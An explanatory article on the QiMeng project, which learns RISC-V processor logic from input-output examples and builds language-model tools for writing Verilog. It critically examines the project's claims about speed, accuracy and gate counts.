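# QiMeng: the Chinese Academy of Sciences project on automated processor design

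## How processors are designed, and what had been automated before 2021

QiMeng is a research programme at the Institute of Computing Technology (ICT) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that aims to design processors, and the basic software that runs on them, without human engineers. Its leader is Chen Yunji, a processor architect. The name is Chinese for giving a beginner first instruction, and English accounts often translate it as "Enlightenment". The programme became known in June 2023, when the team reported a working processor whose logic a program had learned in under five hours from examples of correct behaviour. The team had sent that chip, QiMeng-CPU-v1, to the factory in December 2021. A faster successor, QiMeng-CPU-v2, followed in 2025. Neither processor involved a language model, but the group has separately built language-model tools that write circuit modules and software.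 Press reports often treat these tools and the two processors as the same work.

The significance of the five hours depends on which part of a processor's design they cover, so this section begins with the whole design process.

### From instruction set to factory

Every processor design starts from an instruction set, the published list of commands the processor must carry out, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another point in the program if a result is zero. The instruction set defines what each command does but not the circuit that does it, so very different chips can run the same programs. QiMeng-CPU-v1 follows RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may use without paying for a licence.

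Engineers then work out the logic by settling the chip's main units and describing each one in Verilog or another hardware description language (HDL). A line of Verilog looks like program code, but it describes wiring. Di Huang, a member of the QiMeng team, gives an example in his slides: `out = ~sel & a | sel & b`. Here `~`, `&` and `|` mean NOT, AND and OR, and the line describes a multiplexer, a switch that passes on `a` when `sel` is 0 and `b` when `sel` is 1.

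The next step is verification, the search for mistakes. Engineers simulate the circuit running test programs, compare its outputs with the correct ones, and return to the Verilog whenever they differ. They must do this before the chip is made, because nobody can patch the wiring afterward. According to *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (Cheng, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a fault in Intel's Atom C2000 processor led Cisco, one of the customers affected, to set aside 125 million dollars for replacements. For the Pentium 4, Intel ran a billion tests of 10,000 instructions each, or 10¹³ instructions in total. Chen's team based its own accuracy target of 99.99999999999%, or one error in ten trillion, on that total. Verification alone took more than 190 days even for the K486, a far simpler chip compatible with Intel's 486.

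Once the logic passes its checks, software does most of the remaining work. A synthesis program translates the Verilog into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. A logic gate computes a simple function of a few bits, such as AND or OR. Other programs place the gates on the chip's surface, build the network that carries the clock signal to them, and route the wires. The designers then send the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Deciding and checking the logic is the front end of the job, and placing and wiring it is the back end. The software is called electronic design automation, or EDA.

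So by 2021 EDA tools automated the steps that follow the writing of Verilog. Huang describes the earlier work of turning design documents into Verilog, and the repairs after failed tests, as "almost entirely done manually". Designers had gradually come to work with more abstract descriptions. They once drew circuits by hand from tables of inputs and outputs, then gained HDLs in the 1980s. In the mid-1990s vendors began to sell high-level synthesis tools, which generate circuit descriptions from more abstract ones. Since the early 2000s most of these tools have accepted C, C++ or a similar language. Machine learning also helped with single steps. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Google's researchers, who used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to place the parts of a chip within six hours. All of these tools needed a formal description written by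 people.

For a new Intel processor, this work took more than 500 engineers up to two years, according to a 2005 figure quoted by Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2024) in *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples*. They also note that one part of the front end, test generation, was already well automated. Manufacturers had programs that produced large numbers of test cases, with their correct outputs, for Intel, PowerPC and Chinese Godson processors.

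### A processor as a function

A processor's clock ticks many millions of times a second. At each tick the registers, small storage cells inside the chip, take in new bits, and until the next tick the gates between them calculate what to store next. Together the registers hold the processor's state, including the program counter, which marks the processor's place in its program. The gates compute a function that takes the current state, the current instruction and any data from memory, and gives the next state and any data to send back. In the notation of Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, this is a transition function T: S × Σ → S, which assigns a next state to every pair of a state in S and an input in Σ.

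In hardware, states and inputs are strings of bits, so T is a Boolean function, one with only 0s and 1s going in and coming out. Two functions of two bits are enough to show how such a thing becomes a circuit:

| a | b | a XOR b | a OR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives the last binary digit of a + b. A designer can build it from its truth table by describing the inputs in each row where the output is 1 and joining the descriptions with OR. The result, (NOT a AND b) OR (a AND NOT b), takes two NOT gates, two AND gates and one OR gate. This method works for any such truth table, but it can use many more gates than necessary.

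Another way to build XOR uses an expansion that George Boole published in 1854, which treats each value of one input separately. If a is 0, XOR reduces to b; if a is 1, it reduces to NOT b. A multiplexer can therefore compute XOR by using a to select between b and NOT b. In general, F(a, b) = (NOT a AND F(0, b)) OR (a AND F(1, b)), and repeating this step breaks a function of any size into choices on one bit at a time. Chen's team built its learning method on this expansion.

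The difficulty is the size of the truth table, which has 2ⁿ rows for a function of n input bits. Cheng and colleagues count 1,798 input bits and 1,826 output bits for their processor, so its table would have more than 10⁵⁴⁰ rows, too many to store or fill in. They calculate that the number of possible tables with that many inputs and outputs is a 1 followed by about 10⁵⁴⁰ zeros, and present this as the largest search space of any object that a machine has designed. This number is a weak measure of difficulty because it depends only on how many bits go in and out. By the same count, an adder for two 64-bit numbers has a search space of 1 followed by more than 10³⁹ zeros, yet students can design one. A processor is hard to design because its function contains a lot of irregular logic and tolerates very little error.

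### Church's problem

In 1957, at a summer institute on symbolic logic at Cornell, the American logician Alonzo Church asked whether circuits could be derived automatically from a statement of what they should do. Given a requirement in a suitable formal system, the task was "to find recursion equivalences representing a circuit that satisfies the given requirement", or to show that no such circuit exists (reprinted in Drucker and Rabinovich, *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems*, 2025). The QiMeng team places its work in this tradition. The Institute of Computing Technology's *Breakthroughs in the State Key Laboratory of Processors* (2024) dates the vision of automated processor design from Church's question, and Zhang and colleagues write that the problem has occupied several Turing Award winners and "remains unsolved".

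The version of the problem that logicians usually mean has been solved. Büchi and Landweber's 1967 report, *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies*, gave an algorithm that takes a requirement written in a formal logic of time steps, decides whether any finite-state machine can meet it, and constructs one if so. The 1969 journal version is the standard reference for the solution.

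Finkbeiner uses the example of an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of two clients may use a shared connection. The requirement is a formula with three clauses: the arbiter never grants access to both clients at once, every request from the first client eventually gets a grant, and so does every request from the second. The algorithm turns this formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the signals and tracks whether they still comply, and then into a game on the automaton's states. One player picks the requests and the other picks the grants. The second player wins if the endless sequence they produce satisfies the formula, and a winning strategy for that player defines the circuit. Büchi and Landweber proved that one of the two players always has a winning strategy, and that a finite memory is enough to carry it out. In the arbiter game, the second player can win simply by ignoring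 the requests and granting access to each client in turn.

The problem was solvable in principle, but the early methods were impractical. For the logic that Büchi and Landweber used, the computation needed for the first step grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials as formulas get longer. With the temporal logic that researchers adopted in the 1980s, the growth is doubly exponential. Pnueli and Rosner showed that no general algorithm can exist for systems of two or more independent processes. Practical tools came only in this century. Their successes include an arbiter for AMBA, an industrial standard for connections within a chip. In the 2025 round of the field's annual competition, the best dedicated tool solved 1,297 of 1,586 specifications. The experiments in *Natural Synthesis* (2026) solved 1,467. In these experiments, the language model GPT-5.5 proposed a circuit in Verilog,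 and a model checker, which either proves a circuit correct or finds a run in which it fails, returned counterexamples for repair. Industry has adopted little of this work so far.

Zhang and colleagues have a point if their claim is read more loosely. Church's wording was vaguer than the later textbook problem and, as Drucker and Rabinovich note, he did not confine it to finite-state systems. There is still no general solution for infinite-state systems, but this hardly matters for a chip, which has finitely many states. Scale is a better defence of the claim, because a method that works for arbiters is a long way from one that works for a whole processor.

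The work on the QiMeng processors addresses a different problem, which Cheng and colleagues define in terms of an oracle, a source of correct answers that computes some function φ from n bits to m bits. The learner may query the oracle with at most N inputs. From the resulting input-output examples, it must construct a function ψ that agrees with φ on all but a tiny fraction ε of the possible inputs. In practice the oracle is a software simulator of the instruction set, or an existing processor that implements it.

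This is harder than Church's problem in one way. A formula covers every case, so an algorithm can prove its answer correct, but examples cover only the cases they show. The first three rows of the table above, for instance, fit both XOR and OR. A learner that has seen a tiny fraction of 10⁵⁴⁰ rows has to guess the rest and estimate its accuracy by sampling, which is why ε is needed here and has no counterpart in Church's problem.

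In other ways this problem is easier than Church's. A solution always exists, because the oracle already computes the function. The learner also doesn't have to work out which states the circuit needs for its memory, which is much of the task in Church's problem. People decided that when they wrote the instruction set and the simulator, so the registers and the program counter are among the given inputs and outputs.

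### Earlier learned circuits

Others had already used machine learning to generate circuits, but only small ones. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* lists an adder of 118 gates, which researchers at Nvidia produced in 2021 with reinforcement learning; circuit modules of 186 gates, produced in 2020 with decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions; and modules of about 2,500 gates, produced in 2021 with a combination of several learning methods. Intel's 80486, a processor from around 1990, has 1.2 million transistors, or roughly 300,000 gates, which is about 120 times as many as the largest of these.

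Huang gives about 200, 1,000 and 2,500 gates for the same three projects, so the middle figure differs by a factor of five between two accounts from one team. The adder is also hard to compare with the other circuits, because its function was already known and Nvidia's program searched for a good arrangement of its gates, for which a low count is a merit. The team itself found that this method cannot start without a formal expression of the function. The figures show how far programs had got without Verilog written by engineers, which was plainly well short of a processor. Given that Verilog, ordinary synthesis tools routinely produce circuits of millions of gates.

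Accuracy was the other obstacle. According to the team, no earlier learning method reached 99.99%. That would be excellent for recognising speech or pictures, but a processor that got one instruction in 10,000 wrong would fail long before it finished starting up.

### The group behind QiMeng

Chen Yunji worked on conventional chip design before turning to automated processor design. According to the Institute of Computing Technology's page *Yunji Chen*, he was born in 1983, received his doctorate from the institute in 2007 and became a full professor there in 2012. He spent more than ten years on Godson, also called Loongson, a family of Chinese general-purpose processors, and was a chief architect of Godson-3. He then designed processors for neural networks. Papers on two of them, DianNao and DaDianNao, won best-paper awards at leading computer-architecture conferences in 2014.

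Chen now directs the State Key Laboratory of Processors at the institute, where most of the QiMeng authors work. The project is also connected to Cambricon Technologies, a Chinese maker of AI chips. Tianshi Chen, the laboratory director's co-author on DianNao and many later papers, lists only Cambricon as his affiliation on the 2023 processor paper. Four more of the paper's 19 authors list both the company and the laboratory.

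The group also knew verification well. In 2008, Chen and Qi Guo, another QiMeng author, published work on automatic test generation for Godson, and they later published on predicting bugs before a chip is manufactured. The group built its first learned processor from test cases with known correct outputs, which most design teams use only to find mistakes.

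## 2021 to 2024: a processor learned from input-output examples

The team described QiMeng-CPU-v1 in the June 2023 preprint and in a shorter 2024 paper at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. Both report the same chip and learning method, which builds a decision graph for each of the processor's output bits. Each graph begins as a guess, and the program adds detail wherever the guess proves wrong.

### Guess, split, merge

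The graphs are a variant of binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which date from the 1970s. Each node of a BDD tests one input bit and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. Following the branches down from the top leads to the output value. EDA tools build BDDs from a complete description of the function. The team's version, the Binary Speculation Diagram (BSD), does not need one, because any branch may end in a guess of 0 or 1 that stands in for the part of the graph the program has not yet worked out.

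Cheng and colleagues grow the diagrams as follows:

1. Every output bit starts as a single guess, so the whole processor starts as 1,826 constants.
2. For each guess, the program samples inputs that lead to it and gets the correct outputs from the oracle. If these are all 0 or all 1, that value becomes the constant. Otherwise the guess needs splitting.
3. The program groups guesses whose functions appear to share structure. All members of a group then split on the same input bits in the same order.
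4. It finds the input bit that most improves accuracy on the samples. Using Boole's expansion, it replaces each guess in the group with a test of that bit and two new guesses.
5. It compares the new branches on further samples, up to a million per node, and merges branches that agree on every one.
6. It tests the circuit. If a test fails, it draws more examples from the test cases and returns to step 2.

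Once the tests pass, the program writes the diagram out as Verilog, node by node.

Splitting never lowers accuracy (the team's Theorem 1). A constant guess set to the more common output is right as often as that output occurs. After a split, each half can use its own more common output, which is at least as accurate as keeping the old guess in both. If the splitting continues to the end, the BSD becomes an ordinary BDD and is exactly right.

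The theorem does not guarantee that accuracy improves quickly. For example, a constant guess for a XOR b is right half the time. Splitting on a leaves accuracy at 50%, and then splitting on b raises it to 100%. Carrying out every possible split on a function of about 1,800 bits is infeasible, so the method depends on merging branches. *Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* reports that when the team tried ordinary decision trees, which do not merge branches, the number of nodes exploded and the design failed.

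### An 8-bit adder

Both papers include a small worked example, an adder for two 8-bit numbers. Its inputs are the bits a₇ to a₀ and b₇ to b₀, and its outputs are the nine bits c₈ to c₀ of the sum.

To decide which outputs to group, the team defines the Boolean distance between two functions as

Dist(f, g) = C(f) + C(g) − C(f, g),

where C counts the nodes needed to build a function, or both functions together. The top output bit, c₈, takes 23 nodes and c₇ takes 43, but a joint diagram takes only 46. Their distance is 23 + 43 − 46 = 20, the number of nodes that can serve both. For c₈ and c₄ it is 23 + 25 − 37 = 11. A larger "distance" therefore means more shared structure, the opposite of what the word suggests, and the program groups c₈ with c₇. In a real run it cannot count the nodes of functions it has yet to learn, so it estimates C by growing a small, rough BSD for each.

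For this group the program first splits on a₇ and then on b₇, the top bits of the two numbers. If both are 0, the sum cannot reach 256 and c₈ is always 0. If both are 1, c₈ is always 1. If they differ, c₈ equals the carry from the lower seven bits. The other output, c₇, equals that carry when the top bits agree and its opposite when they differ. So the eight branches reduce to two functions that still need work, the carry and its opposite. The program detects such matches by comparing branches on 10,000 samples. (The papers instead merge c₈ with c₇ in the cases where the top bits differ. That must be a slip, since the two are then always opposite, but the count of two is right.)

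Repeating these steps produces an adder with 139 nodes. The team estimates that splitting in a random order, without grouping or merging, would produce about 2¹⁶ (65,536) nodes.

Addition suits decision diagrams unusually well, but diagrams for the middle bits of a product grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, whatever the order of the splits. QiMeng-CPU-v1 avoids this problem because its instruction set, RV32IA, has no multiplication instruction. RV32IA consists of the basic 32-bit integer instructions and a set of atomic memory operations, which let programs share data safely. The team writes that the method can produce processors for other instruction sets if examples are available, but the adder is weak evidence for that.

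### The finished chip

*Automated CPU Design by Learning from Input-Output Examples* and the preprint give these figures for the processor core:

| Property | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Instruction set | RV32IA |
| Input bits | 1,789 or 1,798 |
| Output bits | 1,826 |
| Examples used for learning | fewer than 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) |
| Nodes in the diagram | about 1 million |
| Logic gates | 4,272,680 |
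| Manufacturing process | 65 nm |
| Clock frequency | 300 MHz |
| Core area | 275,934 square micrometres |
| Core power | 14.46 milliwatts |

The same sentence appears in both papers with different numbers of input bits, presumably because two digits were swapped in one of them. The difference does not affect the conclusions below.

The manufactured chip started Linux (kernel 5.15) and ran SPEC CINT2000, a standard set of integer programs. On Dhrystone, a small benchmark from 1984, it performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX of 1991. *QiMeng-CPU-v2* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports its speed as about 16,000 Dhrystone passes per second. That is slow for a 300 MHz chip, but no earlier learned circuit could run Linux. Linux uses a wide range of instructions, and errors in common ones would soon stop it.

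### What took five hours

The five hours cover learning the core's logic on a cluster of 68 servers with two processors each, for a total of up to 340 server-hours.

The team compares this with a core that its own engineers designed for the same instruction set, with registers that behave identically. The manual design took about 5,000 person-hours, which the team divides by five hours to claim that its method is 1,000 times faster. But this compares hours of labour with elapsed hours. Ten engineers working full time would finish 5,000 person-hours in about three months, so the saving in calendar time is large but less than a thousandfold. To support the claim, the papers cite the 190 days that verification took for the K486, which they convert to 4,560 hours by counting all 24 hours of each day.

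Zhang and colleagues' statement that the method completed "the entire front-end design" in this time holds only for the core. The chip also contains a clock generator, an Ethernet controller and an SD card controller, which Cheng and colleagues state they left out of the comparison, along with all back-end work. Commercial tools synthesised the core's Verilog into a netlist, and the team used scripts to produce the layout. The papers give no figure for the time people spent writing the learning program or preparing the simulator and tests.

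### What the oracle already contained

Every example came from an oracle that people had built, either a simulator or an existing processor, which already computed the whole function the program had to learn. People had also chosen the registers. The Institute of Computing Technology nevertheless calls the chip the first "designed without human intervention", and the 2024 paper uses almost the same words.

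Recorded test cases could not fully replace such an oracle. A branch thirty splits deep applies to only about one random input in a billion, so to sample it a million times, the program must construct inputs that reach it and obtain the answers on demand.

The researchers reply that all this material exists anyway, because design teams need test cases to verify any processor. This is a good argument for an established instruction set such as RISC-V, because free simulators were available and the examples took little extra work to produce. For a new instruction set, somebody would have to write the simulator first, though a conventional project would need one too. The claim "without human involvement" is too broad, but no engineer wrote or debugged the core's logic, which is normally the most laborious part of front-end design.

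The claim that the method "discovers" the von Neumann architecture is weaker. In a 1945 report, John von Neumann described a computer with a control unit, an arithmetic unit and a memory that holds both program and data. Cheng and colleagues examined the learned diagram and found a control unit near the top, which the program had generated first, and an arithmetic unit below it. Further down they identified smaller modules, such as an instruction decoder and a unit for loading and storing data.

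Much of this organisation was already present in the examples. Each one contained an instruction, a program counter and data from memory, so the stored-program design was built into the oracle. The bits that specify an instruction's operation also affect many outputs, so a program that always splits on the most useful bit will tend to test them early, which sorts the remaining logic by operation. It is interesting that recognisable modules emerged without anyone specifying them, but the program is better described as having recovered them than as having discovered them.

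The team's experiment with pipelining supports this reading. A pipelined processor starts one instruction before it has finished the last, which the instruction set does not prescribe. The method produced a two-stage pipelined version that ran at 600 MHz, but only after the team added the internal states of an existing pipelined design to the examples. The team says its next step is to produce a pipelined processor without this help. The limit comes from the BSD, which can only produce processors "without any invisible states", according to the 2025 paper on QiMeng-CPU-v2.

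### How accurate is the processor?

Both papers report that the processor met the team's target of less than one error in 10¹³, but neither the theory nor the published tests show that the error rate is that low.

The theoretical support is Theorem 2, which deals with mistaken merges. Two branches that differ on a fraction r of their inputs will still agree on K random samples with probability (1 − r)ᴷ. The expected error from merging them is r(1 − r)ᴷ, which is always less than 1/K. From this the authors derive that, after T merges, the probability of an error rate above δ is at most

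T / (Kδ).

This shows that mistakes become rarer as the number of samples grows. But the team used at most a million samples per node. With K = 10⁶ and δ = 10⁻¹³, the bound for a single merge is ten million, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. (This calculation and those in the rest of this section are not in the papers.) Lowering the bound to 5% for one merge would take 2 × 10¹⁴ samples, about 180 times the number of examples in the whole training run. A sharper proof would not help, because two branches that differ on one input in 10¹³ will pass a million-sample comparison 99.99999% of the time.

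The accuracy figure therefore rests on testing. Before manufacture, the team ran the design on FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable logic, using more than one billion instructions from existing programs, according to the preprint. A billion independent trials without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. That is impressive for a learned circuit, but it is 30,000 times the claimed rate. The evidence is weaker still because programs repeat the same instructions in loops, so the trials are not independent. The finished chip later ran Linux and SPEC CINT2000, which adds evidence, but the papers do not report how many instructions those runs involved.

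Conventional designs may not meet this standard before manufacture either. Intel had simulated about 2.4 × 10¹¹ clock cycles of the Pentium 4's logic by tape-out. In that many cycles, the processor could execute fewer than a tenth as many instructions as the ten trillion test instructions from which the team derived its target.

A low average error rate can also hide a serious fault. RISC-V has an instruction that jumps to another point in the program if two 32-bit numbers are equal. Two random 32-bit numbers are equal only once in 4.3 billion pairs, so a million random samples would almost certainly contain no such pair. Every output in the sample would be zero, and a circuit learned from it would always answer "not equal". That circuit would be right on 99.99999998% of random pairs but useless as a processor, since ordinary software constantly relies on such comparisons.

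This is why the examples from existing programs matter. Real programs often compare equal numbers, and the method requires the diagram to be correct on every example. If a case is missing from the examples but turns up in a test, the failure leads to further splits, which make the case easier to find. For instance, once the top 20 bits of both numbers are fixed and equal, the remaining 12 bits match once in 4,096 samples. The structure of a BSD also helps, because an error can be traced to a particular branch and repaired there. According to the paper, neural networks offer no comparable way to fix a single failed test. Still, a rare case that appears in neither the random samples nor the test programs would go unnoticed.

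### Four million gates

The reported gate count is inconsistent with the reported area. Dividing 275,934 square micrometres by 4,272,680 gates gives 0.065 square micrometres per gate. *A near-threshold RISC-V core with DSP extensions for scalable IoT Endpoint Devices* (2016) describes a conventional RISC-V core, also at 65 nm, that occupies 0.068 square millimetres. That core is equivalent to 46,900 simple gates, or about 1.45 square micrometres per gate, 22 times as much. Even in Nangate's open cell library for the finer 45 nm process, a two-input NAND gate takes up 0.798 square micrometres.

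The gate count probably describes the circuit before synthesis simplified it. By the papers' figures, the diagram had about a million nodes, and each node acts as a multiplexer, which takes four gates (one NOT, two ANDs and one OR). The reported total is exactly four times 1,068,170. According to the papers, the commercial tools produced a netlist in the GTECH format, which consists of idealised gates that do not yet correspond to the cells of any manufacturing process, as the online guide *Logic Synthesis* explains.

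At 1.45 square micrometres per gate, the finished core would have room for about 190,000 gates. If so, the commercial software removed about 95% of the gates as well as translating the design. The processor would then be roughly 75 times larger than any earlier learned circuit, rather than 1,700 times as claimed, provided the older figure of 2,500 gates refers to an optimised circuit. The learned core would still be about four times the size of the conventional one from 2016, although the two implement different instructions.

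## 2025 to 2026: a faster processor and tools built on language models

QiMeng-CPU-v2 is superscalar, meaning it can run several instructions in the same clock cycle, whereas its predecessor, QiMeng-CPU-v1, runs one at a time. The team published the newer processor in 2025 and, in the same year, set out a separate plan to design whole chips with language models.

### How QiMeng-CPU-v2 runs instructions together

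A processor normally can't run two instructions at the same time if the second needs the first one's result. If the first computes r1 = r3 + r4 and the second computes r2 = r5 + r1, the second has to wait for r1 unless the processor can supply its value early. Since 1996, designers have studied predictors, which are circuits that work out the missing value from the processor's recent history. In *Automated Superscalar Processor Design by Learning Data Dependencies*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues have a program learn the predictor from examples.

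The program starts from a finished single-cycle processor, which v1's method could provide, and adds a predictor. In every clock cycle, the predictor checks how many of the next few instructions it can supply with data, and that many then run in parallel. The team's model for learning the predictor, called a State-BSD, has two parts.

The first part, the state-selector, chooses which of the processor's internal values to keep in a small buffer. The program designs it by simulated annealing, a search method that begins with a random choice and keeps making small changes. After each change, a software simulator measures how much of the data needed by the instructions would have been in the buffer. The program keeps every improvement, and it keeps a worse choice with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where ΔE is the size of the loss and T shrinks as the search goes on. Accepting worse choices early helps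 the search get past mediocre solutions.

The second part, the state-speculator, is a BSD that the program builds much as it did for v1. It takes the current instruction and the buffered values, and outputs the predicted data and one bit indicating whether the prediction is usable.

That bit is needed because passing on a wrong value makes the processor compute a wrong result, while holding back a value the speculator could have predicted only loses one clock cycle. Many conventional designs can tolerate wrong guesses because they later compare each guess with the true value and rerun the affected instructions. Cheng and colleagues describe no such recovery in v2, so they trained the speculator until it made no wrong predictions, even if it missed some correct ones. They then checked it with an SMT solver, a program that either proves a logical statement or finds a counterexample. This check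 is stronger than any that v1 went through, but it covers only the speculator.

People made more of the decisions in this design than in v1's. The team specified three separate predictors, modelled on conventional processors, for data from memory, the program counter and the general registers. It also chose four arithmetic units and a 2 KB buffer for each predictor. The learned predictors supplied 70.5% of the data that instructions needed from one another, compared with 74.9% for predictors that engineers had designed for the same architecture.

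### Where the 382-fold gain comes from

The team reports that v2 has about 17 million gates and completes about 6.2 million Dhrystone passes per second. It is 382 times as fast as v1 and close in speed to Arm's Cortex-A53, a phone processor core from the 2010s. As with v1, the gate count probably describes the circuit before synthesis, since the reported area of 0.80 square millimetres would leave only 0.047 square micrometres per gate.

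Parallel execution cannot explain the gain in speed, because four arithmetic units could make the processor at most four times as fast at the same clock rate and with the same memory. A better explanation starts with how slow v1 was. At 300 MHz and 16,200 passes per second, it needed about 18,500 clock cycles for each pass. A pass takes roughly 300 instructions on a simple RISC-V core, so v1 spent around 60 cycles on each instruction. Adding or comparing two numbers takes far fewer cycles, but fetching data from memory outside the chip can take that many. Most processors avoid these waits with a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, but the papers on v1 do not describe one.

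The team's own tests point to memory as well. Cheng and colleagues measured v2's Dhrystone score with and without the speculator in each of the three predictors:

| Predictor | Passes per second without speculator | Passes per second with speculator |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter | 9,655,000 | 9,962,000 |
| General registers | 5,973,000 | 6,267,000 |
| Memory | 16,220 | 3,986,000 |

The first two make a difference of 3% and 5%. Without the third, v2 drops to exactly the score that the team reports for v1. (The right-hand column should presumably show the same complete processor three times, and the paper does not explain why the scores differ.)

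A second test varied the size of the buffer. Increasing it from 1 KB to 2 KB made the processor about 19 times faster, but increasing it again to 4 KB made almost no difference. (This follows the speed-up ratios in the paper, since some of the scores printed beside them are ten times too low.) A cache shows the same pattern when it becomes just large enough to hold a small program's data. The memory predictor therefore seems to act as a cache, and most of the 382-fold gain seems to come from removing v1's long waits. Learning such a unit automatically from examples is still notable, but the 382-fold gain is a poor measure of how well v2 runs instructions in parallel.

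v2 and the Cortex-A53 are comparable on one small benchmark in simulation, but the comparison is difficult to assess because neither version of the paper gives v2's clock rate or describes its memory system. The preprint reports 2.3 cycles per instruction on an FPGA and 6.2 million passes per second in simulation. At 300 instructions per pass, the two figures together would require a clock above 4 GHz, which is implausible for this kind of core at 28 nm, so they probably come from different set-ups. The conference version omits the cycles-per-instruction figure. The Cortex-A53 is also a 64-bit core with floating-point and vector instructions, whereas v2 handles 32-bit integers and, like v1, has no multiplication instruction.

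There is better evidence that v2 works correctly than there was for v1. The team ran more than 10¹² instructions from Linux, the SPEC benchmarks and other programs, a thousand times as many as it reported for v1 before manufacture. The calculation used for v1 would put the upper limit on v2's error rate at about 3 × 10⁻¹² at best, still 30 times the team's target. The team's 2026 review of both processors, by Guan, Cheng and colleagues in *Data-Driven Automated Processor Design*, nevertheless reports an even higher accuracy for v1 than the team first claimed.

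It is unclear whether anyone has made and tested a v2 chip. Both versions of the 2025 paper describe a 28 nm tape-out as under way, and their performance figures come from FPGAs and simulation. On their project website in December 2025, Zhang and colleagues described only v1 as "taped-out". In a profile of QiMeng published a month earlier, the World Internet Conference (2025), an organisation based in Beijing, called v2 a "processor core" and did not mention a chip.

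### The plan for a processor model

In June 2025 Zhang and colleagues described how the processors and the group's language-model tools might eventually become one system. The system would be built on the Large Processor Chip Model (LPCM), a language model specialised in chip design. Two agents, programs that use the model and design tools, would handle hardware and software.

Ordinary language models read text, but much of a chip's design consists of graphs, such as diagrams of how data flow between units. Writing a graph out as text can put neighbouring parts far apart. The LPCM would therefore process graphs with a separate neural network, and training would match each graph with its description in words.

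The other problem is a lack of training data. One large public collection of code contains 80.6 million Python samples and only 1.91 million in Verilog. Examples that follow a single design from its specification to its layout are rarer still. The team plans to train a separate model for each stage of design and connect the models in a chain to generate complete examples for training the LPCM. An error at one stage would carry over into all the later ones, so the plan depends on good automatic checks.

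Each agent would work in two nested feedback loops. The hardware agent's outer loop tries different ways of dividing a processor into modules and drops those that perform badly. In the inner loop, the LPCM writes a module in Verilog, and the agent converts it into a BSD and compares the BSD's outputs with the correct ones. Where they differ, the agent splits the faulty nodes, as in the method behind v1. The software agent's outer loop searches for faster versions of a program, and its inner loop tests each version and repairs any that no longer work.

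The hardware agent's inner loop needs an oracle, as v1 did. For a new kind of chip, somebody would have to build that oracle first, even though the stated aim is to start from a description in ordinary language.

The roadmap has three phases. In the first, the team builds separate tools on general-purpose language models, combines their parts into the two agents, and uses the data they generate to train the LPCM. In the second, it rebuilds the agents and tools on the trained LPCM. In the third, better tools produce better data, which in turn produce a better model, in a cycle that Zhang and colleagues call "self-evolution" and link to John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines. They place their current work in the first phase, before the LPCM is trained, and state that neither processor used it. They present v1 and v2 as early versions of the hardware agent's loops, but this description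 came after the fact, since v1 was sent for manufacturing in 2021.

In an earlier position paper from the same institute, *Large Processor Chip Model*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make more modest claims about what exists. They distinguish three levels of automation. At Level 1, people make the main decisions and the model helps with code and settings. At Level 2, the model completes limited tasks alone, such as designing a simple processor core, and at Level 3 it manages the entire process. They demonstrate only Level 1, using a method for rendering three-dimensional scenes as their example. They write that the model at this level may simply be a general one such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek.

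It is unclear whether the team has since trained an LPCM of its own. The World Internet Conference's profile mentions "constructing" one but gives no model name, size or test result. The team's language-model tools do have names and published scores.

### Writing Verilog from a description

The CodeV models turn descriptions in ordinary language into Verilog. To train them, the team needed many descriptions paired with correct code. Language models are better at summarising code than at writing it, so the team had a model describe existing Verilog, first in detail and then more briefly. This produced about 180,000 training pairs for the first version.

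CodeV-R1, a model from 2025, writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. The team first trained it to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model and then applied reinforcement learning. To set the reward, an automatic test program ran each generated circuit alongside a correct one and compared their outputs. The model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On its first attempt, it solves 68.6% of the tasks in VerilogEval v2 and 72.9% of those in RTLLM v2, two standard collections of small design problems.

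Zhang and colleagues say these scores match or exceed those of DeepSeek-R1, a general model with 671 billion parameters. This is true on RTLLM, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.7%, but on one of VerilogEval's two types of task it scored 79.1%, about ten points above CodeV-R1's overall figure. CodeV-R1's scores are still good for a specialised model with about a hundredth of the parameters.

It is a weak guide to how CodeV-R1 would compare with the general models of late 2026, which are far stronger than DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.5 did well on the formal specifications described earlier, but that test differs too much from VerilogEval for a direct ranking. Prompts also affect the results. In *VeriInteresting*, Collini, Hennessee and colleagues (2026) tested general and specialised models on two Verilog benchmarks and found that some prompting effects appeared only with particular models.

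Another limitation is the small size of the problems. *QiMeng-ChipV-RTL* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that solutions in VerilogEval average 16 lines of code. In RealBench, a benchmark the group built from open-source hardware, solutions average 241 lines, and the descriptions are 197 lines long instead of six. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general model from early 2025, rarely produced even syntactically valid Verilog for modules of more than 750 lines, despite having ten attempts.

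ChipV-RTL uses several agents for these longer tasks. One divides the module into parts and writes a code skeleton, and another finds the passages of the description relevant to each part. Further agents fill in the parts separately and merge them. If the result fails simulation, the system traces the faulty signal back through the code and retrieves the relevant passages again.

This works only if each piece of code depends on a small part of the description. To test this, Lyu and colleagues used language models to estimate how strongly each line of code relates to each paragraph of the description. They measured the spread as an entropy between 0, where a line depends on a single paragraph, and 1, where it depends on all of them equally. The average was 0.73 across RealBench and 0.82 for a programming puzzle about as long as one of the hardware modules. The difference is in the expected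 direction, but a single puzzle cannot represent software in general.

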